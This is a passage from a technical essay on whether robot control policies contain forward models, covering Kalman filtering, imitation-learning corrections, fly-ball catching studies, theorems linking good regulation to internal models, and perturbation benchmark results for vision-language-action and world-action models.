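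Real sensors are noisy, so a controller also has to decide how far to trust a reading that disagrees with its prediction. The standard solution is the Kalman filter. It assumes that the state $x_t$ of the robot and its surroundings changes according to $x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + v_t$, and that the sensors deliver $y_t = C x_t + w_t$, where $v_t$ and $w_t$ are random noise. With a one-step delay, the filter updates its estimate $\hat x_t$ of the state by

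$$\hat x_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + B u_t + L_t\,(y_t - C\hat x_t).$$

The terms $A\hat x_t + B u_t$ are the forward model, and $u_t$ is the efference copy. The expression in parentheses is the comparator. The Kalman gain $L_t$ determines how much of the discrepancy goes into the new estimate.

For the gripper, the state is $e$, with $A = 1$, $B = -1$ and $C = 1$. The Kalman gain is $\Sigma/(\Sigma + W)$, where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the error in the filter's current estimate and $W$ is the variance of the sensor noise. Suppose the estimate is 8, the sensor reads 9 and the command is 6.4. If $W$ equals $\Sigma$, the gain is 0.5 and the new estimate is $8 - 6.4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.1$. If $W$ is nine times $\Sigma$, the gain is 0.1 and the new estimate is 1.7. A purely reactive controller has no prediction to weigh against the reading, so it treats the 9 as the true error.

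### A network that corrects this way

*Neural optimal feedback control with local learning rules* (Friedrich, Golkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a neural network that does all of this. Butlin and colleagues cite it as a good example. Separate groups of units represent the estimated state, the prediction error and the command. The network learns $A$, $B$, $C$ and the Kalman gain while running, by adjusting its connections to reduce its prediction errors.

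For longer delays, the exact method would recompute every estimate made since the delayed reading, which Friedrich and colleagues considered implausible for a brain. They used a shortcut:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + B u_t + L\,(y_{t+1-\tau} - C\hat x_{t+1-\tau}),$$

where $\tau$ is the delay in steps. The network compares an old reading with its equally old estimate, then applies the correction to its present estimate. The shortcut can count the same disturbance more than once. With the gripper's two-step delay, both estimates made before news of the bump arrived would be 8 cm off, and each would produce its own correction. A small $L$ limits the damage. In their tests the shortcut performed only modestly worse than the exact method.

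In one of these tests, a controller had to push a simulated mass to a target within ten steps, using noisy and delayed readings. Friedrich and colleagues compared their model-based controller with a reactive one that turned each delayed reading directly into a command. They optimized the gains of both, so the reactive controller could have a lower gain when the delay was longer. The model still helped, even without a delay, because it filtered out noise. With a delay, it also estimated the current state from the old reading.

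Another test used a simulated flying body with two wings and a 100-millisecond sensory delay. An agent trained by policy gradient, a form of trial-and-error learning, overshot its target and had to turn back. The new network flew to the target with no significant overshoot. Anyone who recorded only whether each agent arrived could have missed the difference in their paths.

The most direct evidence that the model mattered comes from simulated arm movements in a force field, which pushed on the hand as it moved. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the network's hand paths changed over training much as human hand paths do. When Friedrich and colleagues turned off learning in the part of the network that issues commands, the results were almost identical. The network had therefore adapted mainly by improving its estimates of where the hand was.

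The network uses its model only to estimate the present state, then applies a reactive rule, $u_t = -K\hat x_t$, to the predicted state. It learns this rule by trial and error. It does not use the model to compare candidate commands, as the predictive gripper controller did in the version without a delay. An assessor who looked only for systems that use a model to compare possible actions would therefore miss this network, even though it is closer to what AE-2 describes than a planner like AlphaGo is. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that using the model to choose commands would have made transfer to other goals easier.

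### Recovery that comes from the training data

A policy can learn recovery from demonstrations without learning a forward model. But if a person steers the gripper so well that it never strays more than 1 cm from its intended path, a policy cloned from those demonstrations might output almost anything when the gripper is 8 cm off.

Now suppose the person also demonstrates recoveries from 8 cm and 5 cm short of the goal and from 6 cm past it. The recordings contain pairs of distance and command such as (8, 6.4), (5, 4) and (−6, −4.8), and a policy that fits them will output 6.4 after an 8 cm bump. The person chose 6.4 because they had learned how far the gripper moves for a given command. If $b$ had been 0.5, they would have commanded 12.8 to produce the same movement, and the policy would have copied that. The policy's output suits the value of $b$ because the demonstrator's did, so the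 policy need not estimate $b$ itself.

Researchers have long collected such data deliberately. In DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011, the robot runs its partly trained policy and makes its own mistakes. An expert then labels each situation the robot reached with the action they would have taken. If the gripper drifts to 3 cm, for example, the expert labels that reading with a command of 2.4. The researchers add these labels to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat. This is meant to stop errors from compounding. With plain behavior cloning, the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, whereas under suitable conditions DAgger keeps the growth roughly linear.

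DAgger lets an unfinished policy drive the robot, then requires an expert to label the situations the robot encountered. DART, which Michael Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead injects noise into the demonstrator's commands. The noise knocks the robot slightly off course, the demonstrator corrects it, and the dataset records the command the demonstrator intended. Laskey and colleagues tuned the noise to resemble the errors the trained policy would later make.

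Recordings like these are excellent data for learning a forward model. The noise doesn't depend on anything in the scene, so if the gripper moves 2 cm further whenever the noise adds 2 to the command, $b$ must be 1. The engineers in O'Regan and Noë's *Titanic* story learned what their levers did in much the same way. But the cloning objective only trains the policy to reproduce the intended command, and a policy can do that perfectly while ignoring what the noise reveals about $b$.

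Developers still use corrections, on a larger scale. In 2025, Physical Intelligence trained its π*0.6 model partly on episodes in which a person took over after the robot had gone wrong, and the training data for π0.7 include such episodes too. When a policy trained this way recovers from a bump, the corrections in its training data are already a good explanation. The policy may still have a forward model, because a large network might develop one if that helped it fit the demonstrations, but recovery alone gives little reason to think so.

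*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction. It defines a world model as a system that predicts how the world will evolve, including under the robot's interventions, and excludes policies that make no explicit prediction, however well they perform. It also argues that manipulation requires more than the current observation, because a robot has to deal with contact, hidden objects and changes it cannot undo. This is a fair caution against generalizing from the gripper, which can overshoot by 12 cm without breaking anything. Even so, a policy trained on enough corrections might slow down near fragile objects because the demonstrators did.

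### Catching a fly ball

People also do things that seem to require prediction but may not. The standard example is the outfielder problem of how a baseball player gets to the right place to catch a high ball. An obvious answer is that the player predicts where the ball will land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes Saxberg's version, in which the player perceives the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, uses them to simulate its flight internally, and then simply runs to the predicted landing point.

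The main alternative relies on a fact about projectiles. Let a ball in flight for a total time $T$ approach a fielder at horizontal speed $v$, and suppose it will land exactly where the fielder stands. Ignoring air resistance and the fielder's height, at time $t$ the ball's height is $\tfrac{1}{2}g\,t\,(T-t)$ and its horizontal distance is $v\,(T-t)$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the ratio of the two:

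$$\tan\gamma = \frac{g\,t}{2v}.$$

For a fielder standing at the landing point, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grows at a constant rate. If $g$ is 10 m/s² and the ball travels 40 meters in 4 seconds, the tangent is 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 after one, two and three seconds. For a fielder standing 10 meters too far back, it is 0.38, 0.67 and 0.75, so its growth slows. For one standing 5 meters too close to the batter, it is 0.6, 1.33 and 3.0, so its growth speeds up. A fielder can therefore run forward when the growth slows and backward when it speeds up. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

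McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed skilled fielders running forward or backward to catch balls from a machine 45 meters away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent of their gaze's elevation angle at zero. A fielder who follows this rule passes through the right place at the right moment without knowing where or when the ball will land. The rule works like the gripper's 0.8, because running backward reduces the acceleration whether or not the fielder predicts that it will.

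A fielder who predicts the landing point would catch the same balls as one who cancels optical acceleration, often along a similar path. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tried to distinguish the two explanations by changing the ball's flight. Eight varsity baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and chased virtual balls around a room 40 feet square (Brown University, 2010). Some balls followed physically impossible paths. A fielder who had calculated the landing point from the start of the flight should have kept running toward it when the ball left its normal course, while one who was canceling optical acceleration should have responded to the change.

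The players' movements matched optical acceleration cancellation, but not trajectory prediction or a third theory in which fielders run so that the ball's image traces a straight line. Warren, the senior author, said players "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

For someone assessing a robot, the method is more useful than the result. Trajectory prediction concerns the ball's motion, which the fielder does not cause. Even if Fink and colleagues had found that players predict the landing point, this would not have shown that players model how running changes what they see. The players may well have used forward models to control their legs, but the experiment did not examine this. The experiment does show that people can perform a skilled action that looks predictive while using current visual information, which ordinary successful catches could not have revealed.

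In a 2015 review, Huaiyong Zhao and William Warren considered how far this extends to other actions. They distinguished three positions, which *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* summarizes: currently available stimuli drive action (strong online control), an internal model of the world drives it (strong model-based control), or the two combine (hybrid views). Zhao and Warren rejected the strong model-based position and concluded that people normally control their actions online, but turn to weaker offline strategies, such as rules of thumb or spatial memory, when current information is missing.

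Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, objected that researchers had inferred too much from the paths people take. They simulated a person walking to intercept a moving target. Their online controller steered to keep the target at a constant bearing, while their model-based controller used a version of the Kalman filter and chose movements that minimized an expected cost. With little noise and no delay, they could fit either controller to the other's average paths across a wide range of settings. This repeats the gripper's first result in a much more realistic task.

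Straub and Rothkopf then added noise and delay at levels plausible for people. The model-based controller still intercepted the target in at least 75% of trials under every condition, but the online controller's success rate fell quickly as noise increased, and fell further with a longer delay. They infer that people probably use some form of internal model, since people intercept targets reliably, but grant that their simulations don't prove it.

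The comparison somewhat favors the model-based controller, because it contained a model of the delay, whereas Straub and Rothkopf do not report retuning the online controller to cope with it. Lowering the gain was enough to fix the reactive gripper, and might have prevented some of the failed interceptions too. But the results of Friedrich and colleagues suggest that tuning would not have closed the gap completely. Straub and Rothkopf also point out that variation between trials can distinguish controllers whose average paths are the same. This applies to robots too, so a recovery study that reports only success rates or typical paths discards useful evidence.

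More recent work on fly balls has reopened the case for prediction. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, proposed that fielders combine what they see with an assumed ball size and an assumed strength of gravity. In the simplest case, the estimated time until the ball comes down is

$$T_c = \frac{2 s\,\dot\gamma}{g\,\theta},$$

where $s$ is the ball's physical size, $\theta$ is its apparent size and $\dot\gamma$ is the rate at which the fielder's gaze rises. The fielder keeps updating this estimate, and a related estimate of the landing point, while running. So the proposal differs from a single calculation at the start of the flight, and is closer to a hybrid view.

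If fielders assume Earth's gravity, they should make predictable errors when gravity changes. Aguado and López-Moliner tested this in virtual reality with gravity 10% stronger or weaker, analyzing data from 11 people. Under stronger gravity, participants tended to move away from the ball, as the model that assumes Earth's gravity predicts for people who overestimate the remaining flight time. Optical acceleration cancellation predicts forward movement instead, and adding adjustable parameters to that controller did not reproduce the observed paths.

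The new model missed some effects of gravity on sideways movement. The best fit to the running paths gave Earth's gravity a weight of only about 0.19 and the simulated gravity the rest, so participants relied mostly on what they saw. Their judgments of when the ball would arrive, made after it had disappeared from view, suggested a heavier reliance on Earth's gravity. This is consistent with Zhao and Warren's view that people depend more on stored knowledge when current information runs out, although Aguado and López-Moliner give prediction a larger role while the ball is visible.

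Aguado and López-Moliner note that their model and optical acceleration cancellation make nearly the same predictions when gravity does not change, as in the study by Fink and colleagues. This is plausible for that study's normal flights but less clear for the altered ones, where the ball did not move as it would under gravity. Changing gravity was informative because only the predictive account includes an assumption about its strength. In the gripper example, the corresponding assumption is $\hat b$, and bumping the gripper does not change $b$.

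## Whether reliable correction proves that a model exists

A single recovery from a bump reveals little about whether a robot models the effects of its commands. But perhaps only a system with a model can recover reliably from many different disturbances. If so, an assessor could establish AE-2 from behavior alone. The argument has four premises:

1. The policy recovers from many different disturbances.
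2. Anything that does so must contain a model of what it controls.
3. That model covers output-input contingencies.
4. The policy uses the model in perception or control.

Experiments can settle whether a policy recovers from perturbation. If recovery requires a model, a policy that recovers can't be purely reactive. This requirement is often regarded as proven. According to *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, cognitive scientists have cited two mathematical results, the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, to support the importance of internal models. Whether either result shows that recovery requires a model depends on its assumptions and its definition of a model.

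### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system with a varying state $S$, a regulator that responds with an action $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that the two jointly determine. One of their examples is a hunter firing at a pheasant as it flies past. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

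is as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that achieves the minimum uses a fixed mapping from states to actions.

For the proof, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. In any given state, then, an optimal regulator's actions all lead to the same outcome, and one can keep a single action per state and drop the rest without loss.

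Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model, but most people mean much more by the word. As *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out, their "model" is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, for a problem that lasts one step. If the gripper on its rail has $b = 1$ and no delay, the rule $u = e$ brings it to the goal in one step from any distance, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. This reactive rule is therefore a model of the gripper by Conant and Ashby's standard, so the theorem cannot show that a recovering robot does more than react.

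In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues add that the mapping could be a constant function. If the table had sloping sides that funneled every block into the target, a robot that always made the same motion would be optimal. Low entropy doesn't require success, since the outcomes would also have zero entropy if the robot knocked the block onto the same spot on the floor every time. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe those as unnecessarily complex.

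*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that the proof also assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. John Wentworth relaxed this assumption in a later version of the theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, he wrote that the original might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper.

Conant and Ashby distinguished correcting an error after it occurs from responding to its cause. A cow generates more heat when its blood has cooled, but in a cold wind it starts before its blood cools, because its skin senses the wind. They called correction after the fact "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and concentrated on the other kind, although they thought much of their reasoning covered both. A robot that pushes a displaced block back into place is correcting an error after the fact, which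 was not their main concern.

### The internal model principle

In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved that a linear controller needs feedback of the quantity it regulates to stay stable and on target despite small changes in the system's parameters. It also needs, inside the feedback loop, a model of the process that generates the reference it has to follow and the outside disturbances it has to cancel.

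Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version that uses only sets and functions. It makes four assumptions:

- The whole system eventually settles into behavior that the outside process drives.
- Regulation is perfect, so the error is then exactly zero.
- Outside events affect the controller only when there is an error.
- The controller's states reveal the state of the outside process.

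Under these assumptions, the controller must run a faithful copy of the outside process whenever the error is zero. With no error, the controller gets no new information, yet its commands must keep matching what the outside process does next, so it must generate the same pattern itself.

Wonham's familiar example is the integrator, a component that accumulates past errors. Suppose a spring pulls the gripper 1.6 cm away from its goal at every step, so that $e_{t+1} = e_t - b\,u_t + 1.6$. With $b = 1$, the reactive rule $u = 0.8e$ leaves the gripper stuck 2 cm from the goal, where each correction only cancels the pull. An engineer can fix this by adding a stored quantity $m$:

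$$u_t = 0.8\,e_t + m_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t + 0.2\,e_t.$$

The stored quantity $m$ grows as long as the gripper falls short. It settles at 1.6, which cancels the pull, and the error goes to zero. In the theorem's sense, $m$ models the pull because both stay constant when nothing disturbs them.

But AE-2 concerns the effects of the system's own outputs, here $b$, which the controller does not model. If $b$ falls to 0.5, $m$ settles at 3.2 and the error still goes to zero. The same controller works for any positive $b$ below about 2.86. Its stored value does not identify $b$, since 1.6 could result from a pull of 1.6 with $b = 1$ or a pull of 0.8 with $b = 0.5$. The principle thus supports the claim that some controllers must contain a model, but it is a model of the outside world's contribution. Francis and Wonham's requirements include tolerance of changes in $b$, which a controller can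 achieve without representing $b$.

Perfect regulation is also a much stronger condition than anything robot policies achieve. Wonham himself writes that the principle "crudely represents only a primitive 'intelligence'".

### A model that an observer supplies

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that sense only part of their environment. The agent has an internal state $x$, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading, and the environment has a state $y$. The agent and environment are both deterministic. An observer chooses a "good set" of pairs $(x, y)$, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a nonempty set $R$ of pairs that the agent and environment never leave once they are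 in it.

The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in R\,\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently. If a person started with the same beliefs, knew how the environment works, and saw the agent's action and its next sensor reading, the beliefs that the observer next attributes to the agent would include every state that person could not rule out, and possibly others. The agent also always "believes" that its goal is currently met.

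This means that every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so its attributed belief never changes, and they see no need to take that belief seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues think many systems of interest fall between the two, and that more work is needed on what makes a model nontrivial.

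The reactive gripper shows how much of the model can come from the observer. Suppose its internal state is its latest reading, and the good set contains every position within 8 cm of the goal. With the rule $u = 0.8e$, it is a good regulator both when $b = 1$ and when $b = 0.5$, so an observer can interpret the same controller as having a model in which $b$ is 1 or a model in which $b$ is 0.5. Neither number appears in the controller. Virgo and colleagues would accept this, since they hold that such beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself". But an assessor of AE-2 wants to know about the policy, and an interpretation that fits any gripper the policy can steer doesn't help with that.

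### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues require more of the agent and prove something more useful. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent observes the state exactly and chooses each action from the history and a given goal. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals.

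The theorem assumes a regret bound, which limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi').$$

If $\delta = 0.1$, the agent has to reach at least 90% of the best achievable success probability on every such goal. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy then determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

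$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.9 and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.14 at depth 11 and 0.045 at depth 101. Competence at longer goals therefore requires a more accurate model.

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose a push moves a block left with probability 0.9, and someone asks the robot to push it ten times, returning it to the same spot after each push. The robot can succeed in two ways, either with the block moving left at most $r$ times or with it moving left more than $r$ times. The goal requires a different first action for each outcome, so the robot's first action shows which outcome it is pursuing.

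When $r$ is 8, "more than eight" is the better bet, with probability 0.74. When $r$ is 9, "at most nine" is better, with probability 0.65. An optimal robot therefore changes its choice at $r = 9$. If pushes worked only half the time, it would change at $r = 5$. By varying $r$ and watching only the first action, a questioner can work out how often pushes succeed without seeing any pushes. If the robot is not quite optimal, both the point of change and the estimate are less exact.

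The questioner recovers a prediction of what happens if the robot takes a specified action. With full observation, this is the action-conditioned prediction $P(o' \mid h, do(a))$ that AE-2 requires. So unlike the older theorems, this one supports both the claim that a capable agent must contain a model and the claim that the model covers the effects of the agent's own actions.

The result depends on goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also considered myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. They proved that even an optimal myopic policy places no useful bound on any transition probability. The gripper's reactive rule resembles this case, because each command only has to reduce the current error.

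A regret bound on every goal is a demanding condition, so they also tested agents that violated it. In randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's conclusion may therefore hold for agents that are only good on average, at least in small environments.

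### Randomness and partial observation

Robots see only part of the world through their cameras, and many policies choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For a randomized policy, the proof requires $\delta$ below one half. Otherwise the agent could meet the bound by flipping a coin between the two alternatives, and its choices would reveal nothing about whether it has a world model.

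Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough if the policy is deterministic. The questioner can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If pushes work with probability 0.9, an optimal robot prefers 21 straight successes to one failure, because $0.9^{21}$ is about 0.109 and a failure has probability 0.1, but it prefers one failure to 22 straight successes. These two choices place the probability of a successful push between about 0.897 and 0.901.

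The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states of the world, and the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After the first action, the policy in the proof can move at random until it happens to meet the goal's conditions, because nothing penalizes delay. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

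These details matter for AE-2, which is about how outputs change inputs. The procedure identifies how actions change the state of the world, but an output-input contingency also depends on how that state appears to the sensors. A robot could model how a push moves the block without modeling how the push changes its camera image. The speed of recovery also matters, because recovering through random movement would take far too long to be useful.

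### Whether recovery in one task meets the conditions

Recovery experiments usually vary the disturbance and keep the goal the same, but the theorems of Richens and Cifuentes require a policy that is competent at many different goals. Richens and colleagues explain why by comparing their result with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal. They instead derive a model from a policy and its goals, and if there is only one loosely specified goal, many different models are consistent with the policy.

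Without delay or a spring, the rule $u = 0.8e$ eventually brings the gripper to its goal for any $b$ between 0 and 2.5. An assessor who bumped the gripper a thousand times and recorded only that it always returned could conclude only that $b$ lies in this range. More bumps would not narrow the range, but the assessor could infer that $b = 1$ if they also knew that someone had designed the rule to remove exactly four fifths of the error at each step.

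The 2023 block-pushing policy is far from meeting the conditions. Its task has only two subgoals. At depth 2, with $\delta = 0.1$ and a transition probability of 0.9, the error bound is about 0.45, which is almost useless. Even that bound would require the policy to be competent at a range of two-step goals, including some that involve pushing the block away from the target, but it had learned only one task.

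Policies that follow many instructions, such as π0.7, come closer to meeting the theorems' conditions. The proof requires competence at only a small set of goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also work. However, household instructions rarely require a robot to choose the more likely of two outcomes. The regret bound also compares the policy with the best possible one, which a success rate doesn't do. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time may be nearly optimal at a very hard task or poor at an easy one. Still, the theorems suggest that recovery under many different instructions is better evidence of a model than recovery from many different shoves under one instruction.

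### Yu's equivalence result

World-action models predict a future, for example a short video, and then infer the action that goes with it. If such a model recovers better than a policy that outputs actions directly, behavior alone cannot show that the prediction is the reason, as Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*.

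Let $f(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the model predicts future $y$ after history $h$, and let $g(a \mid h, y)$ be the probability that it then chooses action $a$. Define a direct policy by averaging over the predicted futures:

$$\pi_{\text{direct}}(a \mid h) = \sum_y f(y \mid h)\, g(a \mid h, y).$$

Both controllers then choose each action with the same probability after any given history. The environment responds to the same action in the same way, so the next history also has the same distribution under both. Applying the same reasoning to each later step shows that their entire behavior has the same distribution.

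Yu calls this flattening. It holds in every environment with the same observations and actions, so it covers shoves, moved blocks, locked joints and any other disturbance. If a world-action model recovers from all of them, some direct policy recovers equally often and in the same ways without predicting the future. If "containing a model" means making predictions internally, then no pattern of recovery strictly requires a model.

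Yu also compares what the two kinds of system learn from the same demonstrations. With unlimited data, perfect training, and networks flexible enough to represent the right answer, both choose actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrations. This assumes the world-action model samples from its predicted futures. A version that always followed the most likely future, or ranked several and picked the best, could behave differently, though one could still flatten it.

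These results concern unrestricted policies. They prove nothing about networks of a particular size or about how easy a policy is to learn, so prediction may still be useful. Yu stresses that predicting futures may make learning more efficient and may let a network with limited memory or computing time represent a good policy more compactly. If a world-action model recovers better in practice, these benefits may be the reason, and its better recovery would then not show that it compares the effects of different actions.

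### Predicting a future without specifying an action

A separate theorem in the same paper measures what is missing from a prediction that ignores the choice of action. Yu calls the shortfall an action-specific prediction gap. For a history $h$ and candidate actions chosen with probabilities $\rho(a \mid h)$, the gap is

$$\sum_a \rho(a \mid h)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid h, do(a)) \,\|\, P_\rho(y \mid h)\big),$$

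where $P_\rho$ is the average of the outcome distributions over those actions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. No predictor that ignores the current action can have a lower average error than this, however much data it has.

In the earlier example, a push moved the block left with probability 0.9 and holding still left it in place. If an evaluator asks about each action equally often, the best forecast that ignores the action gives the block a 0.45 probability of moving left, and the gap is about 0.76 bits. On the conveyor belt, where the arm's choice made no difference, the gap is zero. The gap measures how much the robot's choice affects the outcome, and an action-conditioned model can eliminate it.

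A world-action model is not limited to its video forecast, because it also learns which actions go with which futures. Combining the two gives

$$p(y \mid h, a) = \frac{f(y \mid h)\, g(a \mid h, y)}{\pi_{\text{direct}}(a \mid h)},$$

which is a forecast for a specified action. Yu shows that with perfect learning this matches the demonstrations exactly. It gives the true effect of the action only if the demonstrators sometimes took that action, and if nothing hidden from the robot influenced both their choice and the outcome. If demonstrators never pushed a block from the left, for example, their recordings are consistent with such a push moving it or jamming it.

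World-action models usually sample a future and then an action to match it, which reproduces the demonstrators' habits. Even when the forecast is correct, this method doesn't use it for control in Yu's sense. To do that, the system would have to start with several candidate actions, predict the result of each, and choose between them.

### Extracting a model versus using one

Richens's result implies that a sufficiently general agent must contain a model, and Yu's implies that any behavior is possible without internal prediction. These are compatible because the first concerns what can be recovered from a policy's choices and the second concerns how the policy produces them. Imagine a planner that predicts the effects of its actions and does well enough on enough goals to satisfy the regret bound. Someone records its choice for every possible history and goal in a table, and a second robot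 acts by looking up each choice. The extraction procedure uses only the policy's actions, so it recovers the same transition probabilities from the table as from the planner, even though the second robot never predicts anything.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they state that their theorem does not establish any specific use of that model, such as planning. On the strict reading of "modeling", AE-2 requires that use. The argument from success therefore fails at its last premise, even for an agent capable enough that the premises about containing a model hold.

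One could object that the table would be too large to build. If each observation had only ten possible values, there would be $10^{20}$ different sequences of twenty observations, before counting goals or actions. A real network has to choose actions with far fewer parameters, and computing the effects of those actions may be the most compact way to do so. This is a good reason to suspect that a robot that succeeds at many long and varied tasks uses a forward model. Yu's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't limit the size of the direct policy.

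But prediction is the more compact solution only when the task is complicated enough. For a simpler task, a reactive rule can be more compact. The gripper's rule uses a single number, 0.8, for every distance on the rail, and it recovers from every bump without predicting anything. An assessor would have to examine the internal computation of a network that pushes blocks or folds laundry to find out whether it learned to predict or only to react.

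## What recovery from moved objects and pushes shows

Researchers usually test robot policies by disturbing the robot and recording whether it still completes its task. Most of these tests use scene perturbations, which change the objects, the camera or the position of the arm, but not the effects of the robot's commands.

### What a video leaves out

Videos of such recoveries, like the 2023 block-pushing episode, are weak evidence because the people who publish them choose which runs to show and don't have to say how many others failed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen policies in simulation for *LIBERO-MAX*. SmolVLA had the lowest success rate after a mid-task change but still completed 15% of its tasks. If its developers filmed ten independent attempts, they would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one success to publish.

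A video also lacks a control run, meaning the same run without the disturbance. A robot that fails after a shove might have failed anyway, and a shove can help, such as by moving the block closer to its target. MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after a change, completed 264 of 8,000 tasks only when something changed and failed 1,309 with or without the change. Without a control run, an experimenter would have counted all 1,309 as failures to recover.

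### Pairs of runs that differ in one event

Zhang and colleagues built the control run into their benchmark of 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. The runs in each pair have the same task, starting state and random seed. The second run replays the actions of the first until the gripper comes near the relevant object. Then one thing changes, and the policy has to continue from there.

The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight kinds of change: the object to be picked up moves, its destination moves, the camera shifts, noise corrupts the images, the lighting changes, the colors of the scene change, five irrelevant objects appear, or an obstacle appears near the robot's path. The benchmark never reverses the change.

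Every policy's success rate fell after a change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Of the runs that succeeded without the change, between 20.8% and 56.1% failed with it, depending on the policy. SmolVLA lost the fewest percentage points but the largest share of its successes, because it succeeded in only 26.1% of runs without the change. The table shows seven of the fourteen policies, including π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence.

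| Policy | Type | Success without change (%) | Success with change (%) | Share of successes lost (%) | Points lost when target moves | Points lost when camera shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | VLA | 80.3 | 66.9 | 20.8 | 32.0 | 17.9 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 79.7 | 65.7 | 21.6 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | 43.3 | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| SmolVLA | VLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | 56.1 | 23.9 | 14.7 |
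| Cosmos-Policy | WAM | 77.4 | 59.3 | 25.8 | 47.5 | 23.9 |
| HiMem-WAM | WAM | 73.0 | 57.7 | 26.6 | 43.7 | none |
| DiT4DiT | WAM | 65.1 | 39.4 | 42.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |

Moving the target object lowered scores the most for eleven of the fourteen policies. The exceptions were X-VLA, whose score fell most when the camera shifted, and two WAMs, whose scores fell most when noise corrupted the images. A change of lighting lowered most policies' scores by less than four points. So current policies often fail to handle a moved object, the disturbance in the 2023 video.

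WAMs showed no consistent advantage over VLAs, though one might expect them to do better if predicting the future helped robots recover. The three policies with the highest success after a change were VLAs, the next two were WAMs, and the rest were mixed. The average loss was about 17 points for the eight VLAs and 19 for the five WAMs. This is only weak evidence that prediction doesn't help, because the policies also differ in size and training data. One of the WAMs, Fast-WAM, learns to predict video during training but doesn't predict it when controlling the robot.

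### Interruption or an unfamiliar scene

One possible cause of these failures is the delay while a policy finishes its current action chunk. *Closed-Loop Action Chunks with Dynamic Corrections for Training-Free Diffusion Policy* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this delay as a problem when objects move. In the LIBERO-MAX runs, π0.5 typically executed two actions left over from its old chunk after the change before it received a new observation, and Cosmos-Policy executed seven.

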